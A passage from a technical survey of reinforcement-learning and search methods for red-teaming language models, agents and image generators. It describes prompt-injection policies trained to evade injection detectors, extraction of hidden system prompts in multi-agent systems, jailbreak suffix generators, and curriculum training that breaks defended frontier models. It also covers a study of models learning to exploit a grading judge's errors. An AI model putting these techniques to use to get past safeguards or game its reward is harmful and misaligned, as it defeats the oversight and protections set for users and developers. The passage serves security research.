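Rewarding variety did not solve this. When the researchers added a reward for low word overlap between injections, the policy varied its capitalization and phrasing. When they rewarded differences in meaning, as measured by a text-embedding model, the policy put unrelated questions in front of the same core text. Its diversity scores improved and its success rate stayed at 97% or higher, but the underlying attack hardly changed.

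Adding a reward for avoiding detection worked much better. Without this reward, a language model acting as a detector caught 85% of the injections, two specialised classifiers caught 16% and 17%, and a filter for improbable text caught none. After training that also rewarded getting past the language model, none of the four detectors caught any injections, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The target in this test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has no special defence against injections, so the detectors were the main obstacle.

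### Rewriting existing attack prompts

Unlike RL-Hammer, which starts from a plainly stated goal, the policy in *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing attack prompt and rewrites it into a stronger one. The targets are systems in which a coordinator model receives the user's message, chooses a specialised agent to handle it, and may reword the message before passing it on. The attacker wants the specialised agent's hidden system prompt. An attack that would work on that agent directly can fail because the coordinator sends it to a different agent or rewords it in a way that makes it harmless.

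Jia and colleagues train two policies with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The first rewrites the attack prompt to make the specialised agent reveal its instructions. The second writes a wrapper to make the coordinator choose the right agent and forward the prompt nearly unchanged. The first policy's reward measures how closely the agent's answer matches the real system prompt in wording and length, so a partial leak still receives some reward.

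During training, the researchers also store rewrites that improved on the original prompt. When the policy rewrites a prompt, it receives stored rewrites of similar prompts as examples. Without this store, success rates were far lower for almost every type of agent, so some of what the method has learned is in the stored examples rather than in the policy's weights.

The tests covered seven types of agent, with 100 cases each, in simulated systems built on Qwen3-8B. Each policy wrote only one attack per case. The attack reached the intended agent at least 98% of the time and extracted its system prompt in 62% to 89% of cases, depending on the agent type, with GPT-4o as judge. PAIR and TAP, which start a new search for each case, never succeeded in more than 11% of cases. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies but does not train its attacker's weights, succeeded in 14% to 28%.

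The trained policies had one advantage in this comparison, because their training rewards used internal information from a practice system, including which agent the coordinator chose and what it forwarded. PAIR and TAP had only the final answers. However, the practice and test systems used different system prompts, so the policies had not simply memorised what they were meant to extract.

### Reinforcement learning for a single task

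The two methods above use reinforcement learning, which updates a model from scored attempts, and keep the trained policy for later requests. These choices are separate, because amortisation depends on whether the attacker reuses the result of training.

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) presents AutoInject, which uses GRPO to update the weights of its policy, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the main experiments, a new training run begins for every pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal. The run ends when a suffix achieves the attacker's goal without disrupting the user's task, or after 260 queries. These runs therefore meet the definition of per-instance optimisation, with the model's weights carrying information from earlier queries to later ones.

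AutoInject's reward combines the attacker's success, the completion of the user's task, and a graded comparison by GPT-4o-mini of each new suffix with the best one so far. The comparison lets the policy learn before any attempt succeeds. On the full AgentDojo benchmark, AutoInject succeeded on 58.0% of task pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48.0% with GPT-4.1-nano and 11.5% with GPT-5-nano. The best hand-written templates reached 23.6%, 20.5% and 1.6% with the same models. AutoInject could try up to 260 suffixes on each pair it was scored on, whereas a template is a fixed text.

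Other search methods are a fairer comparison, and AutoInject had little advantage over them against small targets. On Qwen3-4B, AutoInject reached 42.5% and an evolutionary search that uses a language model to rewrite candidates reached 40.0%. Both reached 35.0% on Gemma3-4B. TAP with GPT-5-mini as its attacker model did worse than AutoInject on Qwen3-4B, but TAP with GPT-5, which is far larger than AutoInject's policy, did slightly better.

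The gap was wider against GPT-5-nano, a harder target. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, AutoInject had a success rate of 36.57%, compared with 13.9% for the evolutionary search. Chen and colleagues then froze the policy's weights to test how much this result depended on reinforcement learning. The frozen model still wrote suffixes and received the best one so far, but its success rate was only 19.44%. On GPT-4.1-nano, an easier target, freezing the weights lowered the rate only from 97.69% to 88.32%.

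Removing the graded comparison instead, while still training the weights, gave a success rate of 25.00% on GPT-5-nano, and removing both the comparison and the training gave 17.36%. The comparison added about two percentage points when the weights were frozen and more than eleven when they were trained, so it was useful mainly as a training signal. These figures come only from the 144 banking pairs, which were unusually favourable to the attack. AutoInject's 11.5% success rate on the full benchmark implies roughly 7% on the other tasks.

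*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) does something similar for jailbreaks. It adds a small set of weights to the attacker, updates them between rounds of attempts on one harmful request, and resets them before the next request. The control was the same attacker with frozen weights and the same 120 attempts per request. Across three attackers and four target models, updating the weights raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%, and every combination gained between 9 and 23 percentage points. Red-TTT also succeeded on between 23% and 69% of the requests on which the frozen attacker had failed.

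A search for one request needs a single success, so a high average reward is not quite the right aim. Hu and colleagues therefore replaced GRPO's advantage with

A_i = exp(βr_i) / Σ_j exp(βr_j) − 1/n,

where n is the number of prompts in the update. As β grows over the rounds, the positive weight concentrates on the best few prompts. GRPO's formula would favour everything above average. In a test with one attacker and one target, the new formula succeeded on 66% of requests and GRPO's on 50%, while the frozen attacker managed 49%. Replaying the best prompts from earlier rounds mattered about as much, since the rate fell to 46% without it. Updating the weights is therefore not enough on its own to beat repeated sampling when there are only 120 attempts to learn from.

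### Reuse without reinforcement learning

A model can also learn to write attack prompts by imitation. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, began by observing that GCG discards many suffixes that work. GCG keeps the suffix with the lowest loss, but the loss is averaged over the whole target phrase, so it can be low even when the first word of agreement is unlikely. The model then starts with a refusal and continues refusing. When Liao and Sun tried every candidate suffix from GCG's search, the success rate on 30 requests to a Llama 2 chat model rose from 20% to 77%.

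AmpleGCG collected the successful suffixes for 318 requests and trained a Llama 2 model to predict a suffix from a request. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no reward. On 100 new requests, the trained model, also called AmpleGCG, succeeded 83% of the time against the Llama 2 chat model with 50 suffixes per request, and 99% of the time with 200. The test set was deliberately difficult, and even the expanded GCG search had found no successful suffix for 56 of the requests.

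A set of universal suffixes did almost as well as AmpleGCG. Liao and Sun ran one GCG search over 25 requests, kept 257 of the suffixes it produced along the way, and tried them all on each test request. This succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 99% for AmpleGCG with the same number of attempts. A standard universal suffix reached 39%, so most of AmpleGCG's advantage over it seems to come from having many suffixes to try, and only a little from fitting them to the request.

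AdvPrompter, the method of Paulus and colleagues, produces its own training examples. A search builds a suffix token by token, choosing among tokens that the attacker model considers likely and keeping those that make the target more likely to comply. The attacker model then trains on these suffixes. The two steps then repeat, with the improved model proposing better tokens for the next search. The method needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients.

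AdvPrompter is hard to classify, but it fits better with AmpleGCG than with reinforcement learning attacks. Its training step imitates chosen examples and does not weight sampled prompts by their reward. Paulus and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with PPO in the same framework, but left the results out of their main comparison because they were poor. They do note that AdvPrompter has ties to reinforcement learning, since it collects attempts that beat the current policy and trains on them, and Wen and colleagues list it among reinforcement learning attacks.

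On held-out requests, a single AdvPrompter attempt was not clearly better than a universal suffix. Against Vicuna-7B, it succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 37% for a universal GCG suffix and 63% for a universal suffix from another search method. With ten attempts, it reached 88%, slightly ahead of both. Its advantage was clearer against a Llama 2 chat model, where it reached 8% in ten attempts, compared with 2% for the universal suffixes. Training it first on suffixes found with an easier target raised this to 46%. These success rates are based on a keyword search, and a stricter judge gave lower rates for all methods.

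### Learning which tactic to use

Some systems learn from rewards and keep what they learn, but use a separate model to write the prompts. They learn with a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options, receives a reward only for the option it chose, and gradually favours options that earn higher rewards. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies a bandit to a public collection of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics. In each trial, a network with about 2,200 weights scores 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic. A language model with fixed weights turns the highest-scoring combination into an attack prompt, and the result updates the network.

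Over 10,000 trials, random combinations succeeded 25% of the time against Mistral-7B, 9% against Llama-3-70B and 18% against Llama-3.3-70B. With the bandit on its more aggressive setting, the rates were 57%, 45% and 56%. These figures are not comparable with those of RL-Hammer or AdvPrompter, because the bandit chooses the harmful request as well as the tactic. It can raise its success rate by choosing requests that the target model answers more often. That helps a developer who wants examples of a model's faults, but it makes the success rate a weaker guide to how often an attacker would get an answer to one particular request.

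*TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) keeps the request fixed and uses a bandit to choose among 164 strategies, without using the request as input. The strategies are arranged in a tree, so success with one makes related ones more likely to be chosen. A separate module fills in a template for the chosen strategy, sometimes borrowing from earlier successful prompts. The bandit's preferences carry over from one request to the next, so it learns the target model's weak points. With up to ten attempts per request, TRAP had higher success rates than AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP and a fixed text transformation on six of seven target models, at 46% to 98%. The judge that determined these rates also supplied most of the bandit's reward.

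The table sorts the methods by how they learn and by what happens to the result.

| | The result serves later requests | The result serves one request or task |
|---|---|---|
| **Reinforcement learning** | RL-Hammer; the multi-agent policies of Jia and colleagues; bandits that choose tactics (Adaptive Instruction Composition, TRAP) | AutoInject; Red-TTT |
| **Other training or search** | AmpleGCG; AdvPrompter; universal GCG suffixes | GCG, PAIR and TAP, run separately for each request |

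Only the methods in the left-hand column spread their up-front work over many prompts, and only some of those train a model to write the prompts. Kolton and colleagues' image-generator attack has versions in both columns of the top row.

Each comparison in the table needs its own control. Measuring the benefit of reinforcement learning requires comparing the trained model with the same model with frozen weights, given an equal number of attempts, as in the tests of AutoInject and Red-TTT. For a reusable policy, the control is a universal prompt given as many attempts as the policy. RL-Hammer scored 98% on GPT-4o with new requests, but it tends to settle on one wrapper, so it is unclear how much the policy adds beyond a fixed text.

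An attacker can also train a policy in advance and then adapt it to each request. Hu and colleagues did this with Jailbreak-R1. With frozen weights and 120 attempts, it succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, compared with 27.5% for an attacker without such training. When Red-TTT updated the weights during each attack, the rates rose to 70% and 47.5%, respectively. Each kind of training added about 20 percentage points, with or without the other.

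## Which rewards can be verified, and what happens when none is earned

An attack policy learns to write whatever earns a high reward, so it also learns from any errors in how the reward is calculated. A verifiable reward is a training score that a fixed procedure computes without human raters or a learned model of human preferences. Developers widely use such rewards to train models on mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with the correct one.

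Researchers disagree about whether scores from other models count as verifiable. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), which trains a policy to attack over several turns of conversation, describes such scores as non-verifiable and lists them as a risk of the method. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) calls its language-model judges "verifiers". For each goal, one model writes five yes/no questions, and another answers them about the target's response. This procedure is fixed, but the answers still depend on a model's judgment.

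An attacker needs to know whether a computer can calculate a score reliably and whether a high score means that the attack achieved its goal. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*. They call a reward valid if it reflects a real outcome rather than a fault in the evaluation, and they say it has goal integrity if the attack achieved the goal the attacker was pursuing. They also want rewards to be informative, meaning that stronger attacks score higher than weaker ones, which is difficult when nearly every attempt fails.

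### Checking actions and reading scores from the target

For attacks on agents, the program that checks what the agent did can also supply the reward, as it does for RL-Hammer and AutoInject. This reward is reliable and measures exactly what the attacker wants, but it is binary. The attacker gets zero if the agent ignores the injection, and also if the agent follows it but mistypes an account number.

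Faults elsewhere can still produce false successes. Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia give the examples of an offline guardrail (a filter around the model) and one that lets everything through after an error. Their system counts an empty response or an unreadable score as a failure and leaves that attempt out of training, so the policy learns nothing from an outage.

A loss taken from the target model is just as easy to compute, but it is only a proxy for the goal. GCG's loss, for example, measures how likely the target is to agree to a request, not whether it carries the request out. An image generator's noise-prediction loss can also serve as a reward, and it may have the same limitation.

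One of the bank's own rewards shows that a score of this kind can be high even when the policy has not done its task. The policy had to place a given piece of personal information, such as a phone number, in a text so that a detector would miss it, and the reward came from the detector's confidence values. A policy could therefore score well by leaving the number out or changing a digit, because the detector would correctly report nothing and the policy would get credit for evading it.

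The researchers now withhold this credit unless the text contains the prescribed value. This is hard to check because the policy is allowed to disguise the value with unusual characters or separators. On 800 attacker-generated texts, turning each text into an image and reading it back missed the value in 19% of the texts that contained it. An older language-model check wrongly reported the value in 13.5% of the texts that lacked it. The best checker, a specialised model called Jev, kept both error rates at or below 3%.

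### Classifiers that look for harm

When the target is a chat model, there are no recorded actions to inspect, so the reward has to be based on the model's answer. A safety classifier, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, can score answers consistently and with little compute. But most safety classifiers detect harmful content in general, whereas a jailbreak succeeds only if the answer fulfils the original request.

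*TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several classifiers' verdicts with GPT-4o's on 100 answers from each of three sets of harmful requests. A classifier built for HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, matched GPT-4o's verdicts on 82% to 95% of the answers. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, matched them on 62% to 78%. The researchers suggest that Llama Guard 3 detects harmful content without checking whether the content matches the attacker's goal.

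Xiong and colleagues also used different classifiers as the training reward. With the HarmBench classifier, their policy succeeded on 84.5% of HarmBench requests against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The rate fell to 68.5% with Llama Guard 3 and to 38.5% with ShieldGemma. They attribute the drop to the smaller size of these two classifiers. However, the final test also used the HarmBench classifier to judge success, so only the first policy was trained and tested with the same classifier. This may explain part of the drop.

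### How a judge can reward the wrong thing

A language-model judge can take the attacker's goal into account, which a general safety classifier does not. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) has a judge rate how well the target's answer matches the goal and multiplies this rating by ratings of harm and detail, so a harmful answer on the wrong subject earns almost no reward. A similar formula for the attack prompt stops the policy from drifting towards easier requests. Both formulas depend on the judge's rating of the match, which is sometimes wrong.

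The bank's researchers documented such errors in their own training system, which used the language model Opus 4.8 as the judge. They selected recorded successes where the judge's written reasons suggested that the response had gone wrong in a way unrelated to the attack's goal. One researcher then read the goal and the response in all 274 cases and found that none of the attacks had achieved its goal. In an invented example from their paper, the goal is to obtain a recipe for chocolate cake, the response reveals a person's email address and phone number but no recipe, and the judge records a success.

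In each of these cases, the judge gave the policy credit for a goal it had not achieved. The researchers selected the cases because they looked suspicious, so we can't use the number 274 to estimate how often the judge was wrong overall. Liu and colleagues also note that a judge's error does not prove that the policy has learned to exploit it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin's *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) shows that models can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. The researchers used GRPO to train a small model on maths problems, with a judge as the only source of reward. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Before the GRPO training, the researchers fine-tuned the model to give 14 kinds of worthless answer at various low frequencies. They then observed which kinds GRPO made more common.

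In 12 of the main runs, the model learned to exploit the judge. The first kind of answer to spread was always the one with the highest product of the rate at which the starting model produced it and the rate at which the judge accepted it. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that kind in only six of the 12 runs. A loophole is therefore dangerous only if the model is likely to produce answers that exploit it. Without the extra fine-tuning, the model had produced such answers only 19 times in about 175,000 responses.

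Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. When correct answers are rare, a worthless answer that the judge accepts may be the only rewarded answer in its group, and GRPO then gives it a large advantage. On hard problems this advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy ones.

A judge's mistakes mislead an attack policy more when the target is strongly defended, because real successes are rarer. Suppose a judge rewards every real success and 1% of failures. If 10% of attempts succeed, about 8% of the rewarded attempts are false successes. If only 0.1% succeed, about 91% are false, and the policy learns mostly from the judge's mistakes.

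However, an attack policy has less control over the judge than the maths model had, because the judge grades the target's response to the policy's prompt, whereas the maths model wrote the graded text itself. To exploit the judge, the policy has to find prompts that elicit responses the judge misgrades. The bank's 274 cases show that such responses occur, and the maths runs show that GRPO can amplify a judge's errors, but neither study followed an attack policy as it learned to exploit its judge.

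Researchers can test whether a policy has learned only the quirks of its training classifier by using a different judge to score its attacks after training. Xiong and colleagues had three other models judge their attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The success rates ranged from 82.5% to 99.5%, compared with 84.5% for the training classifier, so the policy had learned more than that classifier's quirks. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* used a separate judge and human checks for the same purpose.

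Replacing the judge during training is harder to evaluate. Jev rejected 223 of the bank's 274 false successes, or 81%. But on a larger set of recorded attacks, it also rejected about a third of those Opus had judged successful, so it may have done well on the 274 cases partly because it is strict in general. A small model trained on Opus's verdicts agreed with them 92% of the time on new attacks, but this agreement is of little use where Opus itself is wrong.

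### Training against a classifier instead of the target

Every reward described so far requires running each attempt against the target. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for chat models by training against a safety classifier alone. (This group, at the University of Delaware, is separate from the one behind AutoInject.) The attacker is a small language model that proposes replacements for a few words in a harmful prompt. During training, the reward is the drop in the probability that Llama Guard 4 assigns to the prompt's correct safety label. The attacker first contacts the target after training, when it tries its replacements until a judge labels a response unsafe or the attempts run out.

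This saves money because the classifier is cheap to run, and it avoids the account suspensions that can follow repeated harmful queries. The researchers excluded the most advanced commercial models even from their final tests because they feared suspensions.

A prompt that evades the classifier may not work on the target. Llama Guard 4 reads only the prompt during training, so the reward doesn't measure whether the target will answer. If a misspelling hides a request from the classifier, the target might still refuse it, or the misspelling might garble the request so badly that the answer is useless. The researchers hypothesize that attacks transfer from the classifier to the targets, and they test this on AdvBench.

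The table gives the share of requests for which a judge labelled the target's response unsafe. The untrained attacker uses the same model and the same search, but without reinforcement learning.

| Target | Judge | RL-ATTACK | Untrained attacker | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 4 | 18.0% | 13.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | OpenAI moderation | 19.0% | 14.7% | 12.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Llama Guard 4 | 88.5% | 84.5% | 72.0% |
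| GPT-3.5-Turbo | OpenAI moderation | 58.0% | 38.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Llama Guard 4 | 7.4% | 2.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI moderation | 16.0% | 15.6% | 3.0% |

Training helped in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 19.5 percentage points. Only the largest gain clearly exceeds the margin of error; the others are at most about two standard errors. Most of the attack's success therefore comes from the search and the untrained model's suggestions. The choice of judge also changes the ranking. Against GPT-5.4-mini, PAIR beats RL-ATTACK by 15 points with Llama Guard as judge and loses by 13 with OpenAI's moderation service.

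Scores during development also did not reliably predict how well the final attack worked. Four versions of the attacker each left 68% of responses safe on a small development set, but between 2% and 22% on other prompts. RL-ATTACK tested 99 combinations of training settings and found none that was consistently better.

### When every attempt fails

Even an accurate reward can fail to train a policy when it is sparse, meaning that most attempts earn zero. This usually happens early in training against a strong defence. GRPO compares the attempts within a group, so it can learn only from groups that contain at least one success and one failure.

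Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability s. All K attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − s)^K, and all succeed with probability s^K. The chance that the group holds both a success and a failure is what remains:

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

| Chance of success per attempt (s) | Groups of 15 with both outcomes | Groups of 150 with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
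| 0.0001 | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| 0.001 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 79% | nearly 100% |

Larger groups contain both outcomes more often, but they also use more queries. When s is small, the formula is close to Ks, so the attacker needs about 1/s queries for each useful group, whatever the group size. At s = 0.001, that is about a thousand queries. Useful groups are also rare when s is 0.999. Almost every group then consists entirely of successes, and the policy has little left to learn from that target.

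Real training sets mix easy and hard requests. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore average the expression over all training tasks. A few easy tasks can keep training going. For example, if 5% of tasks have s = 0.1 and the rest have s = 0, about 4% of groups of 15 will contain both successes and failures. The attacker is in a cold start when even the easiest tasks yield no success within the budget. Every advantage is then zero, and more of the same training does not help.

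### Learning more from rare successes

Plain GRPO can stall even when a few attempts succeed. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) traces this to two problems in training a prompt injection policy. First, the policy copies the wording of its few successes before it has found anything that works broadly, and its prompts become so similar that new successes are unlikely. Second, the many failures dominate the update, even though a failure shows only that one approach did not work, while a success reveals an actual weakness.

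PISmith addresses the first problem with an exploration bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its choice of words. The bonus grows when successes are rare and shrinks as they become common. It switches off when the word choices are varied enough, because the prompts would otherwise become nonsense. For the second problem, PISmith gives successes extra weight while they are rare. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so the push towards successes normally equals the push away from failures. The extra weight makes the push towards successes stronger.

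The researchers tested each part against the defended model Meta-SecAlign-8B on 13 sets of question-answering and document tasks. Plain GRPO succeeded in 5% of single attempts. Adding only the extra weight for successes raised this to 9%, adding only the exploration bonus raised it to 57%, and adding both raised it to 87%. Exploration had to come first because extra weight on successes does little for a policy that has stopped finding them.

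A language model judged these attacks, so the figures include its errors. PISmith also did well on AgentDojo, where a program checks the agent's actions. It succeeded in 62% of single attempts against GPT-4o-mini and 24% against GPT-5-nano, compared with at most 23% and 2%, respectively, for hand-written templates.

Neither part solves the cold-start problem. If every attempt in a group fails, there is no success to weight, and the exploration bonus only makes the policy's failures more varied. More varied attempts might eventually include a success, but nothing directs the policy towards one.

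### Giving credit before the attack succeeds

Another approach is to reward failed attempts that seem to be getting closer. AutoInject does this by having a model judge whether each new suffix is more likely to succeed than the best one so far. The probability the model gives to "yes" becomes part of the reward. This probability varies between attempts even when all of them fail, so the group's advantages are no longer all zero. The comparison gets less weight as real successes appear.

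The comparison mattered much less on GPT-4.1-nano, an easier target than GPT-5-nano. Removing it lowered the success rate only from 97.69% to 95.14%, because the policy could learn from real successes. Chen and colleagues thus accept a reward that is less reliable but more informative. The comparison is a guess about which text looks more promising, so a policy could learn to write text that scores well in the comparison without getting closer to a successful attack. That would waste queries but wouldn't inflate the reported success rate, because AgentDojo's program still determines which attacks succeeded.

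Conversations make the problem worse because the outcome arrives only after several prompts. Early prompts can look harmless and still be essential to the final result. Rewarding the policy for the harm in each answer would undervalue these early prompts, but if the reward depends only on the final answer, it doesn't show which prompts helped.

TROJail adds process rewards, which score intermediate steps. Xiong and colleagues based them on two patterns in trial conversations. Inserting moderately harmful prompts tended to make the final answer more harmful, but very harmful prompts triggered refusals and made it less harmful. In successful conversations, the target's answers moved steadily closer in meaning to the original request. One process reward therefore scores the harmfulness of each answer, giving nothing for a refusal, and the other scores its similarity to the original request,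 giving later turns more weight.

The researchers tested the policy on three sets of harmful requests and four open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With up to three attempts per request, a policy rewarded only for the final answer had an average success rate of 81.43%, compared with 86.23% for TROJail. Most of the gain came from Gemma-2-9B, the hardest target for the simpler policy, where the rate rose from 65.39% to 77.75%. On Qwen2.5-7B, both policies succeeded about 92% of the time. On Gemma, the success rate was 75.50% with the harmfulness reward alone and 70.43% with the similarity reward alone, so avoiding refusals seems to have mattered more.

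Process rewards depend on assumptions about how attacks succeed. A response's similarity in meaning to the request is easy to compute, but a polite refusal that restates the request can also score quite high. TROJail limits this risk by including the final answer's harmfulness in the reward.

### Training on progressively harder targets

Another remedy is to change the target instead of the reward. Yin, Jin and colleagues start with a target that the attacker can already defeat occasionally, then continue training the same attacker on harder targets. Its successes against each target give it a starting point for the next. This method, called curriculum learning, is common in other uses of reinforcement learning.

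They tested it on AgentDyn, the harder agent benchmark, with two frontier OpenAI models as the final targets. PISmith and RL-Hammer, trained without the series, both scored 0% against each model. Staged training with PISmith's own algorithm reached an ASR@10 of 93.8% against GPT-5.6-Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6-Terra, with single-attempt rates of 69.6% and 18.3%. The 0% scores therefore reflected the lack of a starting signal and were weak evidence of the models' robustness.

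The results cover all of AgentDyn, including the GitHub tasks the attacker had trained on. On the two domains it had not trained on, it reached 97.0% and 87.8% against Luna and 45.0% and 31.7% against Terra, so it had not simply memorised the training tasks. It also worked to some extent against models outside the series.

Training first against an easy target is not enough. When the researchers changed only the first stage, the ASR@10 against Luna fell from 87.5% to 1.4%. (The 93.8% figure is not comparable because it includes a further stage of training.) The attacker had done well against the unsuitable first target with a crude style of attack that stronger models reject, so almost none of its attacks worked when the second stage began. RL-Hammer, which trains against an easy and a hard target at the same time, may have failed for the same reason.

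Leaving out a stage was equally damaging, cutting the ASR@10 against Terra from 45.0% to 1.6%. The final stage needed some earlier successes to build on. Before it began, the attacker trained without the omitted stage failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. With that stage included, the attacker succeeded in 1.9% of attempts and at least once on 6.1% of the tasks (about 11 of 180), which was enough for training to raise the ASR@10 to 45.0%.

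If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 1,800 failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.17% at the 95% confidence level. Even at the highest of these rates, the formula above gives a success in only about 2.5% of groups of 15, which is evidently too few for training on a normal budget. The method also needs an available model that is harder to defeat than those the attacker can already beat, but easier than the final target. Without one, the cold start remains.

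### Whether search suffers equally

When every attempt fails, a search that receives only success or failure as feedback has no more guidance than GRPO. Most search methods avoid this problem by using more detailed feedback, such as GCG's loss or the refusals that PAIR's attacker model reads. AutoInject's comparison shows that policies can use such feedback too, so the advantage comes from the feedback rather than from search itself.

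RL-ATTACK illustrates the value of detailed feedback with a simpler task, in which the attacker changes a few words to make a classifier misjudge how two sentences are related. Its attacker could see the classifier's probabilities and needed 13 to 16 queries on average. Published attacks that saw only the final label were about as successful but used 1,000 queries. The researchers caution that the two kinds of attack had different budgets, so the gap overstates the effect of feedback alone. Since the label-only attacks did succeed, a search with only success-or-failure feedback can work if its budget is large enough.

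Search also needs fewer successes than training. With s = 0.001, a thousand independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. That success completes a search but gives a policy only one of the many useful groups it needs for training, although what the policy learns can help with later requests.

The *PISmith* experiments compare the two approaches when reward is sparse. Averaged over the 13 sets of tasks, three search methods succeeded in 11%, 16% and 21% of cases, more often than plain GRPO training, which succeeded in 5% of single attempts. On the hardest set, where the user tells the model to output only the answer, two of the search methods never succeeded and the third succeeded 2% of the time. Plain GRPO also never succeeded on that set, and RL-Hammer succeeded 1% of the time.

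PISmith reached 61% on that set without training on it. It trained on 100 examples of a simpler question-answering task, where it succeeded often enough for its exploration bonus to help. The searches had to find their first success on the hard tasks. A search can also make use of easier cases, as when Andriushchenko and colleagues started from a suffix that had worked on another request. Training on easier tasks doesn't guarantee success on hard ones, since Yin, Geng and colleagues trained the plain GRPO and RL-Hammer policies on the same 100 examples without similar success.

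## The image generator's own loss as a reward

Policies that attack chat models and agents can stall because nearly every early attempt gets zero reward. When the target is an image generator with a concept erased, the generator's noise-prediction loss gives the attacker a more detailed score. This loss differs from prompt to prompt even when none of the prompts brings back the concept, so a policy can start learning before its first success. Kolton and colleagues use it as the reward in their attack, ReLAPSe.

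### How a diffusion model predicts noise

A diffusion model learns by repairing pictures that its developers have spoiled with random noise. Usually a separate network first compresses each picture into a smaller array of numbers, written x_0 here. The training program picks a noise level t, often between 1 and 1,000, draws an array ε of random numbers and mixes the two:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

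The value ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level, where the picture is almost intact, to nearly 0 at the highest, where little but noise remains. The network receives the mixture x_t, the noise level and the picture's caption c, and predicts ε. Its error is ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t | c)‖², where ε_θ is the prediction. The noise-prediction loss is the average of this error over pictures, noise levels and draws of noise.

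Suppose, for example, that one number in the array has a true value of 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and ᾱ_t is 0.64. The network receives only the mixture, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.4) = 0.40. If it correctly estimates the original value as 0.8, it can recover the noise exactly, as (0.40 − 0.64)/0.6 = −0.4. If it estimates 0.5, the implied noise is 0, which is wrong by 0.4.

Predicting the noise therefore amounts to estimating the clean picture. If x̂_0 is the picture implied by the network's prediction, rearranging the mixing formula gives

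‖ε − ε_θ(x_t | c)‖² = (ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)) · ‖x_0 − x̂_0‖².

When generating a picture, most image generators predict the noise twice at every step, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt. They then exaggerate the difference between the two predictions so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. An empty prompt is therefore a normal input for these models.

### Why an accurate prompt lowers the loss

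A pale blur in a noisy picture might be a dog, a sheep or a heap of snow, and a caption that mentions a dog rules out most of the alternatives. The network can then estimate the clean picture more accurately, which lowers its noise-prediction error.

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, used this effect to classify pictures. They tried each candidate caption on a picture and chose the one with the lowest average error. Zhang and colleagues later built UnlearnDiffAtk's loss on the same idea. It works because the training objective of a diffusion model approximates the log-probability of a picture given its caption, so for equally likely captions Bayes' theorem gives

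p(c_i | x) ≈ exp(−L_i) / Σ_j exp(−L_j),

where L_i is the average noise-prediction error with caption c_i. A diffusion model that draws objects from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could name the object in 79.1% of ImageNet pictures this way. It had received no extra training as a classifier.

The noise level affects how much a caption helps. When cat and dog breeds were classified using one noise level at a time, accuracy was highest in the middle of the range. With little noise, the picture is clear enough without a caption. With a lot of noise, the factor ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t) is so small that a better estimate of the picture barely changes the error.

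Random variation is a bigger problem. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog, the error varied far more between draws of noise than between the captions "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed", another white breed. The difference between the two captions was much steadier when both had the same noise, so Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues test every caption on the same noise levels and draws.

Concept erasure changes these predictions. *AEGIS* (Li et al.) explains that most methods retrain the generator so that its prediction for the erased prompt matches the original generator's prediction for another prompt, such as a generic phrase or an empty one. Many go further and aim for a prediction that points away from the concept. If the retrained generator's prediction exactly matches the one for an empty prompt, naming the erased concept lowers the error no more than leaving the prompt blank.

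Other words may still lower the loss. When Li and colleagues used the erasure method ESD to remove nudity, the generator's predictions for "naked" also changed, but its predictions for three more distant words changed little. An attacker can search for such words by measuring the loss on a picture of the erased concept, as UnlearnDiffAtk does.

### How ReLAPSe scores a prompt

For each case, the attacker has a reference picture that shows the erased concept and the prompt that went with it before the erasure. A language model with 7 billion parameters writes eight new versions of the prompt. The attacker then adds noise to the reference picture at 12 noise levels and records how well the erased generator predicts the noise with each version and with an empty prompt. The reward for version y_i is

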